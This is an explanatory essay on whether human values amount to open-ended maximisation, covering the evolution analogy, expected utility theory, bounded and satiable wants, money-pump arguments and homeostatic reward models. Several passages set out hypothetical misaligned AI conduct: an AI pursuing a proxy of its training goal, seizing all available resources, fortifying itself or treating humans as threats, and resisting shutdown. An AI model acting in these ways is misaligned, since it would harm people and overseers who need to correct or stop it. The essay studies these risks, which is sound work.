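# Whether human values resemble open-ended maximisation, and whether enhanced humans would keep them

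## What a maximiser is, and why human beings are compared with one

A maximiser is an agent that always picks the option it expects to yield the most of some quantity, such as money or paperclips. Economists and decision theorists have long used the idea to model choice. Writers on artificial intelligence use it to describe a danger: a very capable machine that pursued ever more of one thing might leave no room for anything else. Some of these writers treat people as the known example of general intelligence, so what people want, and whether they ever have enough of it, might hint at what other intelligent agents would want. Others treat people as a case where selecting for one thing produced agents that pursue others, since natural selection favoured genes that spread, but the people it produced invented contraception.

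These roles are hard to reconcile. Someone who eats until full, stops earning at a comfortable income and has two children looks like a poor maximiser of anything. Yet the small family is also the evidence that natural selection failed to make people try to have as many children as possible, and writers who cite it often go on to predict machines that pursue their goals without limit.

### The terms

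A navigation app that compares every route and picks the one with the shortest expected driving time is a maximiser, and its work ends when the car arrives. The usual example of a maximiser whose work never ends is a machine that makes paperclips. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) points out that great skill at reaching goals gives no reason to expect such a machine to feel, at some point, that it has made enough. Open-ended maximisation means pursuing a quantity that is always worth having more of. This is a stronger property than maximising alone, since a concertgoer who compares every seller to get the best chance of a ticket may have no use for a second one.

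A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that a preferred outcome has a higher number. In expected utility theory, the prevailing account of instrumental rationality according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the agent weights those numbers by probability. The score of an act *a* is the sum, over its possible outcomes *o*, of probability times utility:

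EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose someone deciding whether to take an umbrella rates staying dry with both hands free at 10, carrying the umbrella at 8 whether or not it rains, and getting soaked at 0. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and taking it scores 8, so they take it. If the chance is 10%, leaving it scores 9, so they leave it.

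The description can fit people who have no such numbers in their heads. If the umbrella were worth 7.5 instead of 8, the person would act the same way on both mornings. The wiki entry *utility function* notes that the same behaviour can be consistent with several utility functions, and that the agent may represent none of them. The theory also has two easily confused uses. Philosophers mostly offer it as an account of how people should choose, while classical economists, according to a companion entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, often use it to describe how people do choose.

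A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something wanted for what it leads to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, gives an example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. A man wants chocolate, so he wants to drive to the supermarket, so he wants his car keys. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, he still wants chocolate but no longer has any reason to want the keys. Instrumental values change with a person's beliefs about cause and effect, but terminal values can stay the same however much the person learns. Yudkowsky adds that people are bad at telling the two apart in themselves, partly because English uses the word "want" for both.

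That difference matters for an enhanced human, a person whose intelligence has been raised well beyond the present human range by biological or technical means. An enhanced human would presumably hold more accurate beliefs, and so would revise many instrumental values. It is much less obvious whether their terminal values would change too.

A proxy is something an agent pursues that used to go together with another result. Sweetness is one example. Sweet food was nourishing for human ancestors, and a taste for it helped them survive and have children. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, give the example of a squirrel in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. A squirrel hides nuts because it has an urge to, probably with no idea that winter is coming. The few studies they cite found that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of what they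 bury. A squirrel that stored food as part of a plan to survive and breed would presumably take more care to remember where the food was.

Sweetness and nut-hiding used to correlate with inclusive genetic fitness. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) follows the biologist W. D. Hamilton in defining this as a weighted sum of the effects that an organism's behaviour has on its own and others' reproductive success. The weights are degrees of relatedness: one for itself, one half for a full sibling, one eighth for a cousin. A woman who forgoes one child of her own, and thereby enables her sister to raise three more, increases her inclusive fitness, since 3 × ½ is greater than 1. Any children she has only because other people helped her count towards the helpers' fitness instead of hers, which prevents double counting. Biologists use the measure with a qualification that popular versions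 often omit. According to *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026), natural selection leads organisms to appear *as if* someone had designed them to maximise fitness. An organism can appear this way without having fitness as a goal.

### The argument from evolution

The comparison with natural selection usually runs as follows.

1. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, and it favoured any other trait only so far as the trait helped genes to spread.
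2. In the human case this process produced minds that can form goals and plan towards them.
3. People do not try to spread their genes as far as possible. They use contraception, and they eat sweeteners that contain no energy.
4. So a process that selects by one criterion can produce a mind that wants something else, and the gap may show only when the mind gains options that were missing while selection was at work.
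5. Developers train AI systems in a partly similar way. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers according to how well the system's outputs score, and nobody writes the system's goals in directly.
6. So a trained mind may not want what its training rewarded.

The biological half of the argument comes from evolutionary psychology. In the late 1980s John Tooby and Leda Cosmides rejected the model of animals and people as maximisers of fitness. In their view organisms execute adaptations, each of which dealt with a particular matter, such as food, mates or kin, in the environment where it evolved. Yudkowsky took up their phrase in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, which again uses taste buds as the example. They led people to scarce calories fifty thousand years ago and now lead them to ice cream.

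Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) asks why natural selection did not produce people who cared only about reproductive fitness. Such a person would have sex only to reproduce, and would give up sweets once they became harmful. They would not need a separate appetite for food, because they would know they had to eat to survive and have more descendants. Yudkowsky considers such a creature possible in principle, but argues that it did not evolve because learning from rewards came first. Long before any brain could represent the idea of reproduction, animals were learning from immediate rewards, such as the taste of fat. When animals later evolved the ability to plan far ahead, they used it to pursue the rewards they already had. That was a small change, whereas replacing the whole reward system with one explicit goal would have meant rebuilding the brain. Selection for fitness alone thus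 left people with what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", including desires for music, status and sex, and love of their children.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this history as a warning in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), its central example is sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies the taste for sugar but supplies none of the energy that made the taste useful. An AI trained to win human approval might likewise develop a preference that, once it had enough power, it could best satisfy with something as far from human welfare as sucralose is from sugar. On the podcast *Clearer Thinking*, Soares described Oreos and Doritos as the result of a technological upgrade that turned a small difference between what people pursued and what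 helped them into a large one.

Steps 1 to 4 describe one case, which is enough to show that a thing can happen but not how often it does. Getting from "may not want" to "almost certainly will not want", which is closer to what the book maintains, requires knowing how closely AI training resembles natural selection, and the two sides draw opposite lessons from much the same facts. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that selection had to fit everything through a genome of about 750 megabytes, while gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts every number in the system directly. They take this as a further reason for pessimism. They suggest that evolution made some people honest partly because it had no room to encode a complete guide to lying, whereas gradient descent has the room. In Zack Davis's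 dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the optimist argues instead that developers can control the result far more tightly than selection ever could, because they can supply as much detailed feedback as they like. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* likewise compares training to the work of breeders, who choose the traits they want. Evidence about trained systems might decide between these readings, but the evolutionary history cannot.

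In *humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares himself asks for more care in separating two claims. The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that people do not literally optimise for genetic fitness. The second, which he calls more controversial, is that an AI which valued goodness only as people value fitness would produce a bad future. He supports the first with a thought experiment in which someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that does the same job for your genes, but better. Most people would refuse, for reasons unrelated to how many descendants they would have.

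This is good evidence about motives but rather weak evidence about results. One reader replied to Soares that if humans ever settle the galaxy, they will have spread their genes better than any other animal, and done it through their intelligence. It would be odd to say that such a species had failed by the standard of fitness. The objection does not refute step 3, which is about what people try to do.

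### Three questions that are often run together

Arguments that compare people with maximisers usually draw on answers to three questions at once:

- Do people maximise anything?
- Would smarter people want the same things?
- Does the comparison fix its target in advance, or does someone choose the target once the outcome is known?

Most of the evolutionary argument is about whether people maximise anything, and it only partly answers that question. People do not maximise fitness, but they may maximise something else. A childless miser does badly at spreading genes but may still maximise money. Having many desires does not rule out maximisation either. Someone who consistently trades music against food and company may fit a single utility function, and so count as a maximiser in the same thin sense as the umbrella-carrier. Whether the pursuit is open-ended depends on whether the separate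 desires can be fully satisfied, and on whether one insatiable desire is enough to make the whole set insatiable, as some decision theorists argue. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky does not assume that having many desires makes people content with what they have. Near the end he asks what people would do with a billion galaxies, and seems to assume that they would find a use for them.

Technology transformed what people could eat, but their taste for sugar stayed the same. The value survived an enormous gain in power, and only its link to fitness broke. This offers limited reassurance about smarter people, because the gain came from tools and accumulated knowledge, while the brains using them changed little. An enhanced human would have a different brain, and history has no example of one. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss how knowledge affects values in *Human Values Are Contingent*. Once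 it became clear that leaded petrol was damaging children's brains, legislators who had disagreed about regulation found that none of them wanted the damage. They guess that better information would settle some disagreements of this kind but not others, because people also differ in what they want for its own sake.

Knowing whether people are maximisers also would not tell us whether enhanced humans would keep their values. Suppose people maximise nothing and are content with enough. Greater intelligence might leave them content, or it might give them an unlimited appetite for mathematics. A more intelligent miser might find better investments or lose interest in money.

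The first step of the argument is disputed because people disagree about what evolution selected for. A farmer breeds cows for milk, though one could also say he breeds them for "fitness", if fitness means whatever he selects. Davis's optimist argues that, by the standard we apply to the farmer, nature selected people to mate, hunt, find allies and avoid disease, and that people do want many of these things. Kaj Sotala argues similarly in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, and *The Evolution Argument Sucks* begins its case against the analogy by observing that evolution is not a person and has no goals. Soares grants that evolution cannot want anything, but this does not reassure him, because an AI might likewise dismiss human intentions as too incoherent to count as goals.

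If the critics are right that fitness was not the target, nobody can say that people missed it. But people might still be open-ended maximisers of something, and they might still lose their attachment to their families if they were enhanced. Even if the critics are wrong and fitness was the target, we still wouldn't know whether a person can have enough money.

The choice of target affects how one judges a change in values. Soares asks parents to imagine that their children move from biological bodies to silicon and leave their genomes behind. He expects that most parents would go on loving them. That love would no longer help spread genes at all, which is the function it evolved to serve, but nothing would have gone wrong if the target is care for one's children.

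## Decision theory: when a set of wants amounts to open-ended maximisation

The umbrella-carrier in the previous section behaved as if they had put numbers on staying dry and keeping their hands free. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem showing which patterns of preference can be described this way. Writers who hold that rational agents are maximisers usually start from this theorem, but it is easy to read too much into it. It does not imply that a rational agent wants ever more of anything.

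### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is any prospect with known probabilities, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with a single prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives four conditions, or axioms, which in plain words are these:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
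- Transitivity: an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B for certain.
- Independence: an agent who likes B at least as much as A also likes a gamble with B among its prizes at least as much as the same gamble with A in B's place.

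Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

Continuity makes it possible to give each option a numerical score. In the encyclopedia's example, someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. They would be just as happy with Bangkok as with a lottery that gives a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff scores 1, then Bangkok must score ¾. If Amsterdam scores 1 and Cardiff scores 5, Bangkok must score 4. Both scales describe the same preferences, because only the relative sizes of the gaps between scores matter.

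The axioms do not determine which outcomes a person prefers. Someone who wants ten loaves of bread and has no use for an eleventh can satisfy all four axioms, with a utility function that rises up to ten loaves and then stays flat. So can someone who would always like one more loaf, or someone who would prefer to own no bread.

Real people do not always satisfy the axioms, at least when the outcomes are sums of money. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in the 1950s. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of 100 tickets, and there are two choices to make:

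- Either $2,400 for certain, or a gamble with 33 tickets that pay $2,500, 66 that pay $2,400 and one that pays nothing.
- Either 34 tickets that pay $2,400, or 33 tickets that pay $2,500, with nothing on the other tickets in both cases.

Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the 33 tickets for $2,500 in the second. No utility function over money fits both choices, because if winning nothing has utility 0, the first implies that 0.34 × *u*($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × *u*($2,500), and the second implies the reverse.

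A defender of the theory can save it by describing the outcomes more finely. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is perhaps worse than simply ending up with nothing. This redescription seems fair, since people do explain their choices this way. But without a limit on redescription, no behaviour could violate the axioms, as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The research group AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, credits the AI researcher Rohin Shah with the general form of the point. If the exact history of everything an agent has done is given a utility of 1, and every other history a utility of 0, the agent has maximised its utility perfectly. This is true even of a robot that twitches at random or a person who spends a lifetime contradicting themselves.

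The claim that everyone maximises some utility function is true but predicts nothing if the function can be fitted to their choices afterwards. The claim could be false once someone defines the outcomes in advance, for example as sums of money and nothing else. Under that definition, people who choose as Allais expected do not maximise any utility function. For the same reason, asking whether a person is an open-ended maximiser makes sense only for a specified quantity. One can then examine how much they would give up or risk to get more of it.

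### Satiable, bounded and unbounded wants

A preference is satiable if it stops influencing choice once the agent has a certain amount of what it wants. A utility function is bounded if it can never exceed some ceiling. A satiable preference has a bounded utility function, but the reverse need not hold, because utility can keep rising towards the ceiling without ever reaching it.

An agent with the utility function *u*(*y*) = *y*/(1 + *y*), where *y* is the amount of something it has, always prefers more. Its utility is 0.9 with 9 units, 0.99 with 99 units, and 0.999 with 999 units. When it has 9 units, it will refuse a coin flip that leaves it with nothing on tails, however much it would have on heads. Its utility never reaches 1, so the expected utility of the coin flip is always below 0.5. It would need a better than 90% chance of winning to accept such a gamble for any prize. An agent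 whose utility equals *y* would accept the coin flip if heads left it with more than 18 units.

In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramér described a want for money that can be fully satisfied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. He was discussing a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins one coin if heads comes on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds half a coin to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite, yet no sensible person would pay a fortune to play. Cramér suggested that twenty million coins would give a sensible person no more pleasure than ten million. He expected people to dispute this, so he also proposed that the value of money grows as its square root. More money is then always better, but each extra coin matters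 less, and the game is worth about 2.9 coins.

However, the square root has no upper bound, though diminishing marginal value is easy to mistake for one. The table compares five agents that each hold 9 units and can stake them all on a coin flip.

| Utility of *y* units | Does the agent still want more after 10 units? | Prize at which it accepts the coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| min(*y*, 10)/10 | No | None is large enough |
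| *y*/(1 + *y*) | Yes | None is large enough |
| ln(1 + *y*) | Yes | More than 99 |
| √*y* | Yes | More than 36 |
| *y* | Yes | More than 18 |

Four of these agents always want more, but only three of them would ever take the coin flip. A rich person who keeps earning shows that they still want more money, but not whether they would gamble everything for a larger fortune.

Whether a rational agent's utility must have a ceiling is disputed. Continuity, one of the standard axioms, excludes prizes of infinite value. The encyclopedia's entry on the paradox maintains that this guarantees a ceiling, but it doesn't do so by itself. If utility equals *y*, every amount of *y* has a finite value and utility still has no ceiling. A problem arises when the agent must also rank lotteries with infinitely many possible prizes. If its utility has no ceiling, some version of Cramér's game is worth more to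 it than any prize the game could pay out. The economist Kenneth Arrow recommended bounded utility functions to avoid this.

A commenter in *unbounded utility functions and precommitment*, a LessWrong thread, adds that agents whose utility has no ceiling are open to exploitation. Whatever finite prize such an agent wins, it would pay to exchange that prize for a new lottery ticket. Gustafsson restricts his own arguments to lotteries with finitely many prizes, where this problem does not arise. If the argument for a ceiling is right, an agent that would stake everything on a big enough prize is less rational than one that refuses, though the one that refuses would still always like a little more.

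### One insatiable want among many

Some human wants can be fully satisfied. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone on land stockpiles oxygen. Yudkowsky and Soares give this example in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a supplement to their book. They contrast it with the desires for wealth, acclaim and a better world, which they think are satisfied much later, if at all. Evidence from surveys and economic behaviour bears on that claim. Their main point is that an agent with one satiable want and one insatiable want has an insatiable set of wants overall. So an AI with many modest goals would still prefer to use all the remaining resources in the universe if just one of its goals could never be fully satisfied.

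A small example shows how far this goes. Suppose an agent has 1,000 units of some resource, which it can turn into food, *x*, or books, *y*. Its utility is

U = min(*x*, 10)/10 + 0.01 × ln(1 + *y*)

The agent wants only 10 units of food, but it always wants more books, though weakly. It puts its first 10 units of resources into food, because each adds 0.1 to its utility and the first book adds less than 0.01. If using resources doesn't lower its utility, it then puts the other 990 units into books. These add 0.01 × ln(991), or about 0.069, bringing the total to about 1.069. So 99% of the resources go to a want that supplies about 6% of the utility.

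Yudkowsky and Soares are right about this agent, but anyone who inferred its priorities from its spending would get them badly wrong. Losing one unit of food would lower its utility by 0.1, so it would rather give up every book it owns.

Now suppose that using each unit takes effort, which the agent counts as a loss of 0.001. The agent still gets its 10 units of food. The next book is worth 0.01/(1 + *y*), which falls to 0.001 when *y* is 9, so the agent stops there. It has used 19 units and leaves the other 981 alone. Its want for books is as insatiable as before, but a little effort makes it behave as if it had enough. Many people may be like this about money, willing to accept a free fortune but not to work another weekend for one.

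The stopping point depends on the cost of each book, though, even if the agent's values stay the same. If the cost falls tenfold, the agent stops at 99 books instead of 9. If it falls a hundredfold, the agent would like 999 books, which is more than it can make, so it uses all its resources. This matters for enhanced humans as well as for machines, since one of the main effects of greater ability is to make other things easier to get. Someone who looks content today might want more if it took less effort to get. Some costs might not fall with ability, however. An enhanced person might still dislike work or want to spend the afternoon with friends.

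The example also shows that wanting more is different from being willing to take risks for it. With 10 units of food and 990 books, the agent would accept at most about a 0.6% chance of losing everything in return for twice as many books. Because the logarithm has no ceiling, the agent would in principle stake everything on a coin flip for a large enough prize, but that prize would have to be more than 10⁴⁹ books. In a world that cannot hold that many, the lack of a ceiling makes no difference to this choice.

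The outcome is less reassuring for anyone else who needs the same resources. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 units belong to a neighbour who will starve without them. Taking them raises the agent's book collection from 980 to 990, which is worth about 0.0001. If taking them has no downside for the agent and it places no value on the neighbour, it takes them. A concern for the neighbour worth 0.001 would be enough to stop it, even though food matters to the agent a thousand times as much. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point when they say that a powerful AI would have to give up a little to leave humans alone, so it would need some reason to do it. They compare the position of chimpanzees, which are endangered because people want land and timber, even though many people care about chimpanzees and almost nobody hates them. The comparison is a fair warning that a weak concern can lose out when acting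 on it means giving up a lot. An agent with abundant resources might have to give up very little, and then a great deal depends on whether it has any concern at all.

They add that even an agent with only satiable goals might never finish, because it can never be certain that it has succeeded. Their example is an AI that wants only one thing, for a particular car to be red. It could keep checking the paint, gaining a little confidence each time. This turns a satiable want for an outcome into a bounded but never satiated want for resources. But the agent need not use many resources. Suppose success is worth 1, the agent begins with a 1% doubt, and each check halves the remaining doubt. The first check is worth 0.005, the third 0.00125 and the fourth about 0.0006. If each check uses resources worth 0.001, the agent stops after three.

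Defence is a more serious problem. The same AI might build fortifications against anyone who could ever repaint the car, including aliens who arrive millions of years later. Checking reduces doubts about the paint, but the resources needed to hold off a rival depend on the rival's strength. A country that only wants to keep its borders may still arm heavily if its neighbours do. A bounded agent is especially prone to this. The agent with utility *y*/(1 + *y*) and 999 units can gain at most 0.001 from all further growth, whereas removing a 1% risk of losing everything is worth about 0.01. It has about ten times as much reason to protect itself as to expand, and protecting itself may require expanding. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a satiable AI that wanted nothing people have might treat them as a threat, because they could build a competing AI.

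Their last argument is that the messier a set of goals is, the more likely it is to include at least one that is hard to satisfy. If each of twenty wants had an independent 5% chance of being insatiable, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one was. Human wants are numerous and messy, so the argument applies to people too. But a long list of wants is also more likely to include some that restrain the others, such as laziness, a liking for things as they are, or affection for a neighbour. The number of wants is therefore a good reason to expect that at least one is insatiable, but a much weaker reason to expect that this want will control behaviour.

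It also matters what the insatiable want is for. Someone might never tire of hearing live music with friends and want as many such evenings as possible. At present, their lifespan limits the number of evenings long before money does, so the resources of a second galaxy would add nothing. If they could live for a million years, they might have a use for those resources.

### Choosing without maximising

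All the agents so far compare every option and take the one with the highest score. In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed that people mostly take the first option that is good enough and stop looking. He called this simpler method satisficing. One of his examples was a house seller who sets an acceptable price and sells when an offer meets it. An economist can often redescribe such a seller as a maximiser who counts the cost of waiting for more offers. That redescription fails if the seller picked the price out of habit and would keep it even when waiting for a better offer was obviously worthwhile.

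Satisficing limits how long people search, but not how much they take. If the first acceptable offer is ten times the asking price, the seller will presumably accept it. People's standards can also change, and Simon thought they rise when good options are easy to find and fall when good options are scarce. A satisficer whose idea of "enough" rises with every success could keep accumulating indefinitely without ever aiming for the maximum.

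The economist Amartya Sen distinguished maximising, which means choosing an option when no available option is better, from choosing the best option. Suppose a donkey cannot rank two haystacks. Neither is the best option, because neither is at least as good as the other. The donkey can still maximise by eating from either one, since nothing available is better, and eating is better than starving. Gustafsson uses a rule of this kind, on which a choice is permissible if the agent prefers no available alternative to it. An agent can follow that rule without having a single quantity that it tries to increase.

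The donkey's preferences are incomplete, which is different from being indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether a person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. One way to tell incompleteness from indifference is to improve one option slightly, say by giving the two readers a better library. Someone who was indifferent would now prefer that option, while someone who could not compare the two may still be unable to. Philosophers call this inability to compare a preferential gap, and Completeness rules it out.

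Doubts about Completeness are old. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who thought it "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory. The same paper represents an agent with incomplete preferences by a family of utility functions instead of one. Roughly, the agent prefers one option to another only when every function in the family ranks it higher. Experimenters may miss gaps in people's preferences because they often require people to choose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises this problem for the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values, since the people who supply the data usually cannot report that two answers are incomparable. Some economists would reply that a preference is just a disposition to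 choose, and that people always end up choosing something. Completeness holds automatically on that definition, but it no longer describes anyone's values.

An agent with preferential gaps can still want more of something without limit. If every function in the family rises with money, the agent always prefers more money, other things being equal. But the gaps limit what it is prepared to trade. For example, someone who cannot rank their friendships against money may want money without limit and still feel no pull to sell a friendship for any sum.

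Rules that forbid certain acts limit the options an agent chooses from. A merchant who will not cheat, for example, picks the most profitable honest option. A utility function with a huge penalty for cheating would not produce the same behaviour. An agent minimising its lifetime total of cheating would cheat once today to avoid cheating five times next year, but the merchant would refuse. If the rule outranks any possible gain, the merchant also violates Continuity, because no profit could justify even a tiny chance of cheating.

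Absolute priorities of this kind may be rarer than people think. Many people say they would not accept any risk of death for $10, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. In any case, following a rule need not make a person want less. An honest merchant may want profit as endlessly as a dishonest one, though his honesty makes a difference to his customers.

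### Whether inconsistent preferences have to be costly

Some writers on AI argue that capable agents will end up as maximisers whatever they start out as, because any other kind of agent can be exploited. The usual form of the argument is the money pump. In Gustafsson's example, a dean offers someone a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The candidate would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and they prefer the full professorship at $5,000 to the associate post for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes the candidate has the original contract again and is $60 poorer.

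A candidate who foresaw the whole sequence would not go through with it, so Gustafsson gives a version that works against people with foresight. The dean first offers to end the meeting for a small fee, letting the candidate keep the full professorship. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if they refuse that too, the assistant post. The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer. They would accept the assistant post, since they prefer it to the full professorship. They would therefore accept the associate post when it was offered, because they prefer it to the assistant post they would otherwise end up with. So if they refuse to pay now, they will become an associate professor. They prefer a full professorship even with the fee deducted, so they pay. They could have kept the same job without paying by refusing all three offers.

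This is a strong argument against circular preferences, but it is much less clear whether it extends to the other axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that writers on AI have treated such arguments as if they were mathematical results. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention exploitation. Money-pump arguments do reach a conclusion about exploitation, but they depend on further assumptions that may be false.

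Thornley concentrates on Completeness, on which much of the rest of Gustafsson's case depends. Imagine someone who cannot rank a teaching job at home against a research job abroad, and still could not if the teaching job paid £100 a year less. They swap an offer of the teaching job for the research job, and later swap the research job for the teaching job at £100 less. Each swap was acceptable to them, but they have ended up with something worse than they had at the start. Thornley replies that nothing in their preferences forced them to make the second swap. They could follow a policy of never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. This policy protects them from every money pump of this kind, and Thornley argues that it never requires them to act against a preference.

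Gustafsson thinks such policies are irrational because he holds that only the options still available should affect a choice. The better-paid teaching job is no longer available by the second swap, so he regards it as a sunk cost. He also constructs a longer series of offers in which someone with preferential gaps, choosing cautiously at each step, pays at the outset for something they could have kept. This argument also assumes that past options are irrelevant, whereas Thornley's policy takes them into account.

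Gustafsson and Thornley are partly answering different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, and that dispute seems open. The argument about AI needs a prediction about what capable agents will be like, and there Thornley's reply looks stronger. An agent that remembers what it has turned down can avoid the loss without completing its preferences, and people seem able to do this. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* sets out a formal rule for choosing between whole plans that is meant to give the same protection. The opposing view, that any agent which avoids such losses must be maximising a utility function, appears in the debate around *Why Not Subagents*. One reply in that debate is that this view rests on the assumption that the agent judges each trade separately and turns it down if any one of its several utility functions ranks the new option lower. The opposing view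 still has some force, because an agent that sticks to its earlier choices may, after enough of them, behave as if it had ranked everything it has been offered. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) has since tried to use incomplete preferences to design AI agents that do not resist shutdown.

Shah's criticism would apply even if every money pump worked. The twitching robot satisfies the axioms under a suitable utility function, and nobody can take money from it by appealing to its preferences. So consistency alone does not make an agent pursue results in the world. One natural reply is that evolution and AI training both favour agents that achieve things, and an agent with circular preferences achieves less. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, similarly accepts that consistency does not strictly entail the pursuit of goals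 but argues that there is still a pressure in that direction. This seems plausible for agents that already care about some results, since they have a reason to remove conflicts that waste their efforts. But this is an argument about how minds develop, so it needs evidence about actual minds.

Becoming more consistent also does not require wanting more. The dean could exploit the candidate because their preferences ran in a circle. He could not do this to someone who wanted a salary of $5,000 and had no use for a larger one, provided their other preferences were consistent. An enhanced human who noticed and removed every inconsistency in their wants could end up with a satiable, bounded or unbounded utility function, depending on what they wanted at the start.

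## Experiments on hunger, reward and satiation

Hunger and thirst are good for studying wants that have a limit, because experimenters can measure how much someone has consumed and what they do next. Physiologists explain much of this behaviour with set points, which are the levels of bodily variables, such as temperature or blood sugar, that an organism works to restore. For example, people shiver when their temperature drops below its set point and sweat when it rises above it.

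An eleventh loaf of bread was merely useless to the person in the previous section who wanted only ten, whereas going past a set point does harm.

### Reward as a return to the set point

A hungry animal has to learn where food is and how to get it. Psychologists often model this as reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) shows that this need not be open-ended maximisation if reward depends on the state of the body.

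They describe the body's state *H* as a list of variables *h*ᵢ, each with a set point *h*ᵢ*. The "drive" measures how far the body is from all its set points taken together:

D(*H*) = (Σ |*h*ᵢ* − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

The reward from an outcome that changes the body's state by *K* is the fall in drive that it brings:

*r* = D(*H*) − D(*H* + *K*)

The numbers *n* and *m* control how steeply drive grows with distance, and Keramati and Gutkin need *n* > *m* > 1 to match how animals behave. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of its distance from the set point. Suppose an animal's energy has a set point of 100 units and a meal adds 20.

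| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 80 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 400 | −400 |

The meal is worth three times as much to a very hungry animal as to a moderately hungry one. It is worth nothing to an animal that ends up as far above the set point as it was below, and it has negative value for an animal that was already full. Other needs also affect the meal's value, which falls from 400 to about 166 if the animal with 80 units of energy is also 20 units short of water. This fits experiments in which hunger suppressed sexual behaviour.

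An agent that maximises this kind of reward gains nothing by repeatedly starving and eating, because the punishment for getting hungry equals the reward for eating. Over any period, the rewards and punishments add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so the total can never exceed the starting drive. If the animal also cares less about later rewards, the cycle leaves it worse off. Letting its energy fall from 100 to 80 brings a punishment of 400 now, and if a later reward counts for 90% as much, eating its way back to 100 is worth only 360. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting of this kind, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points. An animal can therefore maximise reward in the full technical sense and still want only a limited amount of food.

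The evidence for the model consists largely of simulations that reproduce older animal experiments. These show that the model can produce the behaviour, but not that brains compute drive this way. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* extends the case to brain activity in animals that need salt. Some physiologists also doubt that the body has a stored target, and think that a stable weight, for example, may just be where opposing processes balance. Keramati and Gutkin answer that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. Which description is right makes little difference to whether hunger is open-ended.

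Digestion is slow, so the brain has to estimate what food will do before the body has absorbed it. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected that key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for some animals and the same amount straight to the stomach for others. Only the first group took to the yellow key, and their pecking rose, then fell as they stopped being thirsty. But when experimenters delivered water by both routes, the animals stopped after the same total amount, whatever the split.

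The animals apparently learned what to do from taste, while the water that reached the body determined when they stopped. Learning from taste can lead to errors. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek saccharin because its taste leads the brain to expect energy that never arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares use sucralose to make the same point.

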